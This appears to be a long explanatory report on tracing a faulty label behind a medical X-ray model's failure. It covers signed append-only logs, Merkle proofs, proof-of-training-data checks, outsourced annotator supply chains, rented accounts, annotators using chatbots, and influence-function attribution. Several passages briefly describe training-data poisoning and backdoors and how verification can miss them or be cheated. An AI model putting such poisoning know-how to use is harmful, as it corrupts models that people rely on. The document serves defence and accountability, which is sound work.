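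The NSA guidance calls for signatures on the original data and states that "any subsequent data revisions should be signed by the person who made the change." It encourages organisations to have trusted certificate authorities verify this process and to adopt signature standards that a future quantum computer could not break. The rule is demanding for corrections such as R-031's, which R-031 must sign personally. The rule is less clear for first labels, because the guidance does not specify who signs the original. If adding a label counts as revising the image's record, A-0217 has to sign. If the vendor delivers a finished batch and calls that the original, one company signature could cover the work of all 400 annotators.

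Signatures also do not reveal a missing record. To address this, the guidance recommends an append-only ledger, a log that lets people add entries but not change old ones. Each update is a new entry that notes what changed, so R-031's correction would sit alongside the original "normal" instead of replacing it. In the simplest design, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters or removes entry 500, the hash stored in entry 501 no longer matches, and they have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. A developer that controls the whole log could still do that undetected unless someone outside the company holds a copy of a recent hash.

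Under the guidance, the developer should also verify the database's certificate when a training run opens the database. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database. This rule would be expensive to follow in the middle of a large project, which is perhaps why it helps to have it in writing beforehand. The NSA accepts that developers sometimes need to delete old material. If they keep the hash of a deleted entry, the rest of the log can still be checked, but the evidence in that entry is gone.

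### Proving that one record is in the log

To check one entry in a simple chain, an outsider may have to go through all the entries after it. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The developer hashes each record, combines neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash remains. This hash, called the root, depends on every record in the log.

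With four records, the calculation looks like this, where H is the hash function and h₁ to h₄ are the hashes of the records:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the developer gives the investigator the record, h₄ and h₁₂. The investigator computes h₃ from the record, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the result with the root. With four records, the proof needs only two hashes because each one takes the investigator up a level.

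Every level halves the number of hashes, so the length of the proof grows very slowly. For the 200,000 X-ray records,

2¹⁷ = 131,072 < 200,000 < 262,144 = 2¹⁸

and the tree has 18 levels above the records. A proof therefore takes 18 hashes, or 18 × 32 = 576 bytes. Sending the hashes of all the records would take 6.4 million bytes. Doubling the dataset would add only one hash to the proof.

A hospital could use such a proof to check the record of its own patient's X-ray without seeing the other 199,999 records. However, a short record has few possible contents, so someone could work out what it says by hashing each possibility in turn. Adding a long random number to every record before hashing prevents this.

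When the developer publishes the root matters more than the size of the proof. If the developer publishes it in August 2024, before run 12 begins, the developer cannot later credibly claim that version 4 had the label "collapsed lung". If the developer first publishes a root after the incident, the tree proves only that nobody has changed the records since publication. The root also has to be public, because otherwise the developer could keep two logs and show one root to the regulator and another to the hospital.

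### Which data did the model learn from?

A developer could keep a perfect log of 200,000 carefully labelled X-rays and train the model on something else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls the task of ruling this out "Proof-of-Training-Data". The developer has to convince a verifier that a given dataset produced a given set of model parameters, and a false claim should fail with high probability.

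Choi and colleagues ask the developer to hand over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that developers routinely save during training. The verifier then applies several tests that take less computation than training the model again and comparing the results. Retraining would double the computation, and two runs never end with exactly the same parameters because of small differences in hardware behaviour.

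The first makes it hard to change the data afterwards. Training normally begins from random parameters and takes the examples in a random order, and both depend on a starting number called the seed. Choi and colleagues compute the seed s from the data:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, and r is a number the developer chooses, which allows several experiments on the same data. Changing one label would change the seed and therefore the order of all the examples, so the checkpoints would no longer match the order that the altered dataset produces.

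To check that fit, the verifier uses a side effect of training. A model does unusually well on examples it has just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the measure is

M(d, W) = (average loss on examples held out of training) − (loss on d)

M should jump between the checkpoint before the model trained on d and the one after. If the developer made up a checkpoint, or skipped examples it claims to have used, the jump is missing. In experiments on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, testing 1% of the examples was enough to show the pattern. The team estimated that these tests took 1.3% as much computation as the original training run. The verifier can also retrain any stretch of training that looks suspicious, which takes more computation.

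Hidden additions are harder to catch, because the verifier cannot test examples it does not know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% of different data to one stretch of training, the memory test did not detect it. But the parameters had moved unusually far during that stretch, and retraining that stretch exposed the difference. If the extra data were spread over most of the run, retraining a few random stretches would probably expose it too, but a modest amount in a few places would go unnoticed.

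This is a serious weakness for tracing failures. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors, and that any test much cheaper than full retraining is almost certain to miss a difference of a few examples. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents for their backdoor, and the subcontractor's bad instruction affected 250 labels out of 200,000. The seed would expose a developer that corrected those labels in the log after training, but not one that logged the correct labels beforehand and then trained on a copy with the wrong ones, whether on purpose or by loading the wrong file.

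The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, because nobody can fix the data in advance. The memory test may need changes for image models, such as the X-ray model, which often go through a smaller dataset many times. The verifier also needs access to the data, parameters and code, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) predicts that commercial concerns will make developers hesitant to give it.

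The same paper describes a simple way to cheat, in which a developer first trains a model on private data and then trains it honestly on the declared data. The second stage would pass every check. To prevent this, the verifier also has to know where the starting parameters came from. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists, as an unsolved problem, how to prove that a model was not trained on a given dataset.

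Records might also be forged. An earlier scheme, Proof-of-Learning, accepted a model's history if a verifier could reproduce the steps between its checkpoints. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that if somebody can construct a second history that also passes, the model will seem both to have trained on an example and not to have trained on it, and nobody can tell which history is real. Choi and colleagues designed the seed partly to prevent such forgeries. It stops the ones they knew of, but they do not prove that it stops all of them.

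Cryptography could in principle close the gap. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation was correct without revealing the private information that went into it. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as one showing that the developer knows a dataset that matches an earlier hash-like commitment and produces the model under a stated training method. The developer would not have to show anyone the X-rays. *ZKBoost* does this for XGBoost, which builds decision trees and is much simpler than a deep network. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes another system, ZkAudit, in which the developer first proves that the committed data produced the model and can then answer an auditor's later questions about the data or the model, with a proof for each answer.

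Proving how a model was trained is still far too slow for deep networks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image network that is small by current standards. If a step of the X-ray model took as long to prove and used 100 images, one pass through the data would take 2,000 steps and about three weeks of proving, and training usually takes many passes. Liang and colleagues consider this approach impractical for large language models with current techniques.

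Their own method is much faster because it proves less. The developer commits to a model, the auditor then picks test questions, and the developer proves how well that model did on them. Proving the main calculations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and checking the proof took under half a second. This prevents a developer from swapping in a better model for the test, but it gives no direct evidence about the training data. At most, an unusually good score on a particular text suggests that the model saw it in training.

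For now, an investigator who wants to know whether run 12 used version 4 has to rely on the developer's training logs or on an auditor with access to the data and the model. A published root at least stops the developer from changing its account of version 4 later.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Cryptography can show that a label hasn't changed, but not that it was correct in the first place. The "normal" label on the X-ray could have a valid signature, appear in a log whose root has been public since before training, and be known to have been used in run 12, even though the patient had a collapsed lung. Checking whether the label is correct takes a CT scan or another radiologist. The NSA guidance similarly cautions that content credentials, which are signed records attached to images and other media, can help someone judge where a file came from but cannot by themselves show that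 its content is "true".

The signature shows only that somebody, or some program, used A-0217's key, not that A-0217 looked at the image. A relative working on a shared account would produce the same signature, and so would a script that clicked "normal" every nine seconds. The recorded times can also be wrong, because the log only preserves what the labelling tool reported. Many annotators may never handle a key. If the labelling platform signs on behalf of whoever is logged in, the signature identifies the annotator only as reliably as the platform's login does.

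## Why is it hard to know who labelled outsourced data?

A developer often pays a vendor for labelling and has no direct dealings with the platform that identifies annotators by their logins. The vendor may in turn pay a staffing firm or recruit freelancers through a subsidiary with another name, so each company holds part of the record.

### Several companies behind one rating

Google's arrangement for rating the answers of its chatbot Gemini is unusually well documented, mostly because raters have talked to a union and to journalists. Google hires GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some raters directly, and at least seven subcontractors employ others, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company, Alphabet. To find out who made a rating, Google might have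 to ask GlobalLogic which staffing firm employed the rater, and then ask that firm for the rater's name.

The union and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers from 28 vendors between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Respondents found the questionnaire on social media or through worker networks, so people with grievances may be overrepresented, and the percentages may not hold for the whole workforce. Researchers know even less about some other countries. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), co-written by members of the African Content Moderators Union, relied on desk research and a questionnaire with 81 responses.

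Workers often can't identify the companies above them in the supply chain either. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* cites a 2023 investigation by The Verge, which found that Kenyan annotators on a platform called Remotasks did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, one of the largest vendors. Their projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst", and some annotators did not know what the labels were for. Even if investigators in the X-ray case found A-0217, that annotator might never have heard of the hospital's model.

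Annotators have code names too, and one person can have different names on different platforms. In the first-person essay *I Work in Hollywood*, a television worker who now trains AI is "ri611" on one platform and a different string on another. A developer that buys readings of the same X-ray from two vendors to get independent opinions could get both from the same person and have no way to tell. A vendor's code is useful to the developer only if the vendor includes it in the delivered file. Training requires only the image and the final label, so a vendor can fulfil an order without supplying the code.

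Confidentiality agreements make it harder to fill these gaps by asking people. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes a worker whose agreement stopped her from explaining her job even to her psychotherapist, so she said she worked for a call centre. This is one person's account, but workers under such terms would probably hesitate to tell a hospital's investigator what instructions they had been given.

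### What developers and researchers disclose

Public documents rarely help outsiders find out who labelled the data, and some developers have become less specific. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) compares what Anthropic published about its annotators over time. In a 2022 paper, Anthropic named the platforms it used, Mechanical Turk and Upwork, described how it chose workers, and reported their age, education and ethnicity. For Claude 3, it wrote only that it worked with "several data work platforms", and its statement for Claude 4 is similar. The 2022 paper did not identify individual workers, but an investigator could learn from it which companies to contact.

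*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 academic papers on data annotation, published between 2020 and 2025 at seven conferences. It found "systemic failures in positional legibility", meaning roughly that the annotators' backgrounds and viewpoints are hard to make out. According to the review, researchers usually treat annotators as interchangeable and choose them by past accuracy, speed and agreement with others. Researchers who think that way have little reason to report who labelled what. The review's finding is a judgement based on close reading, and it does not establish what percentage of papers identify their annotators. The review also covers only published research, and much commercial labelling never appears in a paper.

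People who commission labelling also lose information when they don't ask annotators for it. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) points out that annotators are well placed to notice problems in a dataset, such as a group that hardly appears in it, but that requesters have historically not asked them. An annotator in the X-ray case might have noticed that the rule about sharp edges excluded half the collapsed lungs, but without a place to record that observation, it would be lost along with the annotator's name.

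### People leave, and so do platforms

Even a complete list of annotators goes out of date. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, the median worker had been with their current employer for one year, and only 21% had stayed more than three years. A-0217 labelled the X-ray in May 2024, about nine months before the incident report. By then the annotator could easily have left the job, taking any memory of how the screen looked or what a supervisor had said about blurred edges.

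When a labelling platform closes in a country, workers there can lose access to their side of the evidence, because the instructions and task history are on the platform rather than on their own computers. Remotasks, a Scale AI platform, shut down its business in Kenya in March 2024. Privacy International reports that annotators there said it had dropped them suddenly, with hours of work unpaid. Scale AI still existed, so its own records may have survived. Workers can also lose access when a vendor suspends a single account. A former worker on Outlier, another Scale AI platform, told the union's researchers about a three-month suspension that ended only when a manager intervened, and never received a specific reason for it.

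### Rented and shared accounts

An account can also have a verified owner who does none of the work. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade in data-work accounts, most often for Outlier. Pay depends on the country where an account is registered, so a European or American account is worth money to someone in a country with lower rates. Some people buy an account outright, while others work on somebody else's account and split the pay.

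The reporters posted an advertisement offering 40% of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the tasks. Six people in Kenya discussed taking on such work. One said he already worked on a Canadian account whose owner gave him half the earnings. Another said he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

These claims are poor evidence of how common the practice is, because they come from sellers, at least one of whom took $100 from the reporters and never handed over an account. There is better evidence that the market exists, because Business Insider investigated it too. *AI training is booming*, a digest of its findings, mentions at least 100 Facebook groups offering real and fake accounts, and internal Scale AI records showing that the company had fought such fraud. AlgorithmWatch adds that relatives in online gig work have long shared accounts, which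 is less sinister but leaves the same gap in the record.

In the X-ray case, the record describes A-0217 as a radiographer who passed the vendor's test. If the radiographer had rented out the account and the renter had done the nine-second reading, the record would show the wrong person's qualification. The account's error rate would also be misleading. If the owner labelled half the images and got 2% wrong, and the renter labelled the other half and got 18% wrong, the account would have a 10% error rate, which is 8 percentage points away from each person's actual rate.

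### Annotators who ask a chatbot

Even when the assigned worker is at the keyboard, a language model may be making the judgement. A 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues, which first drew wide attention to this problem, estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used a language model for a text-summarising task. The share may be different now, because chatbots and their users have changed a great deal since then.

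More recently, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that model use differed greatly between platforms. It surveyed 250 US participants about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, 150 from Prolific and 100 from Mechanical Turk. Software on the survey page recorded typing, pasting, mouse movements and switches to other browser tabs. From these records and the answers themselves, the researchers judged that under 10% of participants on Prolific had used a model for at least one written answer, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval rates above 98% on their platform, so selecting workers with high approval rates did not prevent model use.

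Xu and Malkin could not confirm which answers a model had written. They also studied opinion surveys, so their results probably apply best to written demonstrations for chatbots. Someone who clicks "normal" or "collapsed lung" leaves much less evidence than someone who pastes in a paragraph. Their figures may also be too low for today, because no participants used browser agents, programs that can fill in a web page by themselves, which became generally available only after the study.

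None of the 50 Prolific participants who were asked not to use AI appeared to use it. Fewer than 10% had used it without the request, so the drop involves only a handful of people. On Mechanical Turk, data quality got worse when the researchers disabled copying and pasting for 51 participants.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, approached the question from the requesters' side. They surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026, of whom 100 had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 38 of them to train models. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using language models. This counts researchers who ever noticed it, and says nothing about what share of the answers came from a model. The most common clues were a style that sounded like AI and suspiciously fast work, each mentioned by 28 people. Only nine had learned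 of it because workers told them. (Nine of the 155 respondents said that they had used generative AI to fill in parts of this survey, too.)

Twenty-five of the 44 removed the suspect answers, 12 kept but flagged them, and six kept them unflagged. A later investigator of those six datasets would have no sign that some of the "human" answers might have come from a model. Some of the removed answers may have been written by people, since none of the clues is reliable.

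Other evidence supports this but doesn't give a rate for commercial labelling. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examined seven survey studies and found significantly more AI-generated answers in those from after 2022. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) collected labels for posts about well-being. The researchers banned AI use, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who copied text from the page, but still concluded that no protocol could fully rule out AI use.

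### Scale AI and Mercor

Incidents at two large vendors give a rare view of what their records contain. The magazine Inc. obtained internal Scale AI documents about "Bulba Experts", a programme to train Google's AI with specialists' help. According to Futurism's summary of the documents, contributors flooded the programme with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and GPT-generated text. The account rests on Inc.'s documents alone. If it is accurate, a record listing "expert" as the qualification would have been false for an unknown part of the data, even though someone at the vendor knew there was a problem.

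Business Insider also found that Scale AI had managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs, which anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the journalists reviewed 85 documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google. If outsiders can edit the instructions, a label's record that cites "version 2.3" no longer proves what the annotator read. Google Docs keeps an edit history, which could show what the instructions said at the time, as long as nobody deletes the file. TechRepublic's account, like the digest on rented accounts, depends on Business Insider's reporting.

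Mercor, a vendor whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had a security breach in 2026. The company confirmed the breach and said it was one of thousands affected by malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used software library (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The attackers may have taken about four terabytes of data, including video interviews, identity documents and a user database, according to court filings and the hackers' own claims cited by The Next Web (2026). The stolen data may also include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors and customers.

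If those claims are right, Mercor had more evidence of who its contractors were than most investigators would need. But none of these reports describes a record linking each contractor to the labels they produced. A breach also makes the identity evidence less trustworthy afterwards, because someone with a stolen identity document might use it to open an account in the owner's name.

*Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reports that at least seven class actions followed. Plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims, and no court had ruled on them at the time. Such monitoring could show whether an annotator had a chatbot open, so the most useful evidence for tracing a label may also be what workers most object to. Meta paused its work with Mercor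 while it investigated the breach.

### Mistakes that would look like the worker's fault

Even if the record is complete and the account's owner did the work, knowing who made a wrong label may do little to explain why it is wrong, because employers set the pay, time limit, training and instructions.

In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, median pay was $15 an hour, and 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task. More than half of those said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. Some workers lose money if they take longer. A worker at the vendor Telus said they had five paid minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours. Anyone who watched only part of it and missed a violation would appear in the log as the person who approved the video.

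Training and instructions were also often poor. Only 15% of respondents called their training highly effective, and 36% said it was not effective. Only 13% said they were adequately trained for every task they received. Half found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, and another 36% very unclear. One fact checker in Florida described instructions that were revised three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that bad instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. Such frequent revisions are a good reason to store the version of the instructions with every label.

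In September 2025, the Guardian reported similar complaints from ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who is quoted in the article, reproduced it in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. One rater's time limit had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, check and rate about 500 words or more. Another worker, with no medical expertise, had to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. In December 2024, Google had told contractors to stop skipping prompts outside their field, and instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. If a dataset keeps the rating but not the note, its users can't tell an admitted guess from an expert's opinion.

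Some ratings did not reflect the rater's own view. When two raters disagreed, they met to reach a consensus, but one worker said that in practice the more domineering rater "bullied the other into changing their answers". If the rater who gave in had originally been right, a log with only the final rating would attribute the wrong answer to them.

Google told the Guardian that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If that is right, finding the rater who gave a bad score would not explain a fault in Gemini.

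A good record can also show that a worker didn't cause an error. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, told the union's researchers that the client wanted proof when errors came from its own AI tool rather than the writers. The writers could find that proof in each document's version history. But Kirk said that answering such complaints felt like it took a quarter of their day, and they had to fix the tool's errors either way.

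### The vendors' side

Vendors do check who works for them. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that all contributors must verify their identity before getting work, and that it looks for fraud in real time, investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. The account manager's complaint about 40 blocked accounts suggests that these checks catch some people. An American student working for Outlier in Germany had also noticed more bans. Scale AI has restricted users from some countries, according to *AI training is booming*, though that presumably shuts out honest workers too.

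AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks, and got no direct answer. A check at sign-up establishes who opened an account, but showing who made a label months later requires evidence from that day. Stricter checks also raise privacy concerns. Scale AI already faces five European privacy complaints over how it monitors Outlier workers. It rejects the allegations.

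Vendors also test the work. Telus rates workers weekly with quality-control tasks, and GlobalLogic gives the same case to several raters. These checks can improve a dataset considerably even when nobody outside the vendor can name any of the annotators. A developer that cares only about average quality may reasonably decide that they are enough, but they are inadequate when someone questions a particular label, such as after a death.

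Secrecy also has a legitimate purpose. Mercor works for competing companies, and a list of who labelled what would reveal which skills each was trying to teach its models. After the breach, Nolan mentioned unconfirmed reports that customers' datasets and details of their secret projects might have leaked. Vendors probably also worry that a client with a list of names would hire the best annotators directly. Most of these concerns are about names and projects, so they are a much weaker reason to withhold a pseudonymous identifier, a stable code whose link to a real name stays with the vendor.

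### What a contract would have to require

A developer can't repair the chain after a failure if it never had the right to see the records. For the X-ray data, the contract would need at least these terms:

- The vendor delivers every individual label, including those that a majority vote or a consensus meeting later overrode, with the annotator's code, the instruction version and the tool settings.
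- Each annotator keeps the same code across batches and subcontractors.
- Every subcontractor accepts the same duties in writing, and the vendor names a new one before sending it any work.
- If the vendor finds that somebody sold, shared or rented an account, it tells the developer which labels came from that account.
- The instructions for each task say whether annotators may use a language model, and the record notes any use that they disclose.
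- The vendor keeps the time limit and the pay rule for each task. An investigator who sees a nine-second reading needs to know whether the annotator lost money after ten.
- Confidentiality agreements let annotators speak to accident investigators and regulators.

The developer would also need the right to test all this before anything goes wrong. It could pick labels at random and ask the vendor to produce, within a week, the person behind each code and the instructions they saw. If a share u of the labels is untraceable, the chance that a random sample of k labels contains at least one of them is

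1 − (1 − u)^k

With u = 5% and k = 60, this is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Sixty labels out of 200,000 is a small audit, but a subcontractor that handled only 1% of the images would probably contribute at most one label, so the auditor should draw a separate sample from each company. The auditor should also contact some of the annotators. If an annotator used a rented account, the vendor would readily name the account's owner, and only a conversation about the work might reveal that the owner had never seen an X-ray.

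The developer has to have the right to audit subcontractors directly, since it has no contract with them and the main vendor may have stopped using them. The audits should also cover security. After a breach like Mercor's, the developer needs to know whether the intruders could have changed any records, and an independent copy would let it check.

Most contracts would probably require records to be kept only for the length of the project, which is too short, because the hospital might use its model for ten years after annotation ends. The contract should therefore require records to be kept until every model trained on the data is out of use and injured patients can no longer sue. The developer can store the coded labels itself. The list that connects codes to names is more sensitive, so the vendor could deposit an encrypted copy with an independent custodian, who would release an entry only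 under conditions specified in the contract, such as a serious accident or a court order.

The custodian would still have that copy if the vendor went bankrupt, changed owners or left the country. The vendor should add to it with every batch, because a company that is closing down may have neither the staff nor a reason to compile the list.

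## How are the training examples behind a failure found?

Investigators can use a list that matches annotators' codes to their names only once they know which of the 200,000 labels to look up. Training data attribution methods narrow the search by ranking the training examples by their estimated effect on the failure. These methods can produce a ranking for almost any failure, even one the training data did not cause, so investigators need to know how the estimate works and how often it is right.

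### Retraining without an example

The direct way to test which images caused a failure is to retrain the X-ray model repeatedly, leaving out one image each time, which researchers call leave-one-out retraining. Even 200,000 runs would not be enough, because random choices in training make two runs on identical data differ slightly, and removing one image often has a smaller effect than this random variation.

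A careful version of this test takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) tested the effect of removing each of only 50 examples from the training data of GPT2-small, a small language model. To average out the randomness, it used 50 random seeds and, for each seed, trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one example missing, for a total of 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 runs. The same procedure for all 200,000 X-rays would take about 10 million runs, or more than 1,100 years on one machine at an hour per run.

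Removing examples one at a time can also miss the cause. If 250 images all teach the model the same wrong rule, the model will still learn it from the other 249 when one is removed. Removing whole groups would solve this, but there are too many possible groups to try them all.

In *Diagnosing AI Misbehavior*, Zhang (2025) trains models on many random subsets of the data, then uses a regression to find which examples tend to be present when the error occurs. If only k of the N examples matter, the number of models needed grows in proportion to k · log N. For 250 bad labels among 200,000, k · log N is about 3,050, and the number of models is that figure times a constant that depends on the setting. Zhang tested the method on poisoned data, where it is reasonable to assume that few examples matter, but this assumption may not hold for an ordinary mistake.

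### The influence-function estimate

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses influence functions, a method from statistics, to calculate, without retraining, how a model would change if one training example had slightly more weight.

Training searches for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss L(θ). If an example z receives a small extra weight ε, training instead minimises

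L(θ) + ε · ℓ(z; θ)

The derivation relies on gradients. The gradient of a loss, written ∇ℓ, is a list of slopes, one per parameter, showing how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. At a minimum of L every slope is zero. The extra weight adds a slope of ε∇ℓ(z), so the parameters have to shift by some amount Δθ until the total is zero again. How far they shift depends on the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives that describes how quickly the slopes of L change. A shift of Δθ changes the gradient of L by about HΔθ, so

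HΔθ + ε∇ℓ(z) ≈ 0

Δθ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

To find the effect on a failure f, multiply this shift by the gradient of the failure's loss. Removing an example means taking away its weight of 1/n, so ε = −1/n and the two minus signs cancel:

change in ℓ(f) when z is removed ≈ (1/n) · ∇ℓ(f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The three terms have the following meanings in the X-ray case:

- ∇ℓ(f) describes how the loss on the missed X-ray, measured against the correct answer "collapsed lung", would respond to a change in each parameter.
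- H⁻¹ describes how easily the parameters move. When many images depend on a parameter, removing one of them hardly shifts it. When only a few do, it shifts further.
- ∇ℓ(z) describes which way the training image pulls the parameters and how hard. An image that the model fits badly pulls harder.

A negative result means removing the image would lower the loss on the missed X-ray, so the image contributed to the failure. A positive result means the image was helping. Koh and Liang's score has the opposite sign because it measures the effect of adding weight to an example. The sign also reverses if an investigator measures the loss on the model's wrong answer instead of the correct one. An investigator therefore has to check which convention the software uses before blaming the images at the top of a list.

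### A calculation with ten images

Suppose a model has been trained on ten X-rays of collapsed lungs, six with a sharp edge and four with a blurred one. The model has two parameters, a and b. Its answer is a for every sharp image and b for every blurred one, where 1 means "collapsed lung" and 0 means "normal". The loss on a blurred image with label y is ½(b − y)².

Three of the four blurred images have the wrong label, so the four labels are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Training sets b to their average, 0.25. When a new patient's image has a blurred edge, the model's answer is much closer to "normal", and its loss is ½(0.25 − 1)² = 0.281.

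The gradient of the failure's loss is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, and the gradient for a wrong label is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. The Hessian for b is 4/10 = 0.4, because four of the ten images depend on b. The estimated effect of removing one wrong label is

(1/10) × (−0.75) × (1/0.4) × 0.25 = −0.047

Retraining without that image would set b to 1/3 and reduce the loss by 0.059, so the estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size. Without the Hessian, the estimate would be −0.019 and would shrink towards zero as the developer added more sharp images, even though those images don't affect b.

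The one correct label has a gradient of −0.75, so the estimated effect of removing it is +0.141, three times the size of the effect of removing a wrong label. A list sorted by size alone would therefore put the correct label at the top.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) points out that the standard score concerns a small change in the weight of the original example. Investigators would often rather know the effect of correcting the label. Koh and Liang's method can estimate this too if ∇ℓ(z) is replaced with the old gradient minus the new one. For one wrong label, the difference is 0.25 − (−0.75) = 1, and the estimated change is −0.188. Retraining gives −0.156. In this example, correcting a label helps considerably more than deleting the image.

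### Adapting the estimate to large models

Koh and Liang tested their estimate on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For a simple statistical model, the predicted effect of removing each of the 500 most influential images closely matched the effect of retraining the model without that image.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. A neural network's loss has a much more complicated shape, and developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets the score as how strongly the trained model responds to extra weight on an example, rather than as a direct prediction of what retraining without the example would do.

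The other obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a modest network with ten million parameters, that is 100 trillion entries, or about 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Koh and Liang avoided writing out the full matrix by calculating only its effect on one gradient at a time, but researchers have since looked for methods that need less computation.

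Gradient tracing leaves the Hessian out. The best-known version, TracIn, uses the checkpoints that developers save during training. At each one it multiplies the gradient of the failure's loss by the gradient of the example's loss, and it adds up the results:

score(z, f) = η₁ · ∇ℓ(f; θ₁)ᵀ∇ℓ(z; θ₁) + η₂ · ∇ℓ(f; θ₂)ᵀ∇ℓ(z; θ₂) + …

Here θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the parameters saved at successive checkpoints, and η is the learning rate at each one. Each term estimates how much a training step on z would have lowered the loss on f. TracIn doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, but it needs the checkpoints.

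TRAK uses random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, then calculates a small stand-in for the Hessian from these lists. TrackStar applies a similar idea to language models' pretraining text. K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC stay closer to the original formula. They treat each layer separately and replace its part of the Hessian with two small tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to two million.

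*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC to make calculating influence feasible for four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The paper checked the scores against a theoretical quantity that influence functions approximate in neural networks, but not against retraining, which would have taken an extremely large amount of compute at that size.

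### Matching text does not show cause

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models and finds long passages in the training data that match parts of the answer word for word. It can search trillions of tokens, and anyone can check a match by reading it.

A match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that the model would have answered differently without it. The same phrase may appear in thousands of other documents. A model can also learn a behaviour from examples that share no wording with its answer, as in the *PoisonForge* experiment, where models inserted years that appeared in none of the altered examples. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) explains that training data attribution "seeks causal influence rather than lexical similarity".

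Text search can still be a good first step when the faulty output contains an unusual name or phrase. It would not help much with the X-ray model, which outputs a single word that also labels most of the training images.

### How do the rankings compare with retraining?

Retraining a model for every training example is impractical, but researchers can retrain enough models to test an attribution method. In one common test, they train many models on random subsets of the data, then use the method's scores alone to predict which models will do better or worse on a given question. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 models, each trained on half the data, and measures how well the predicted order agrees with the actual one.

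Another test is to delete the examples at the top of the ranking and retrain the model. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in training data, for instance by changing "Italy" to "Canada". It deleted the ten highest-ranked examples for each altered name and retrained. The retrained models gave fewer false answers when attribution had chosen the deletions than when simpler methods had. Attribution can therefore find examples that affect a model's answers, at least when someone has planted a few clear ones.

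Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Under the Influence*. They trained small GPT-2-type models on all their text, and matching models on the same text without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test questions that the model trained on all the text got right and its match got wrong, because the removed sentences as a group had made the difference on those questions. They then counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from that group.

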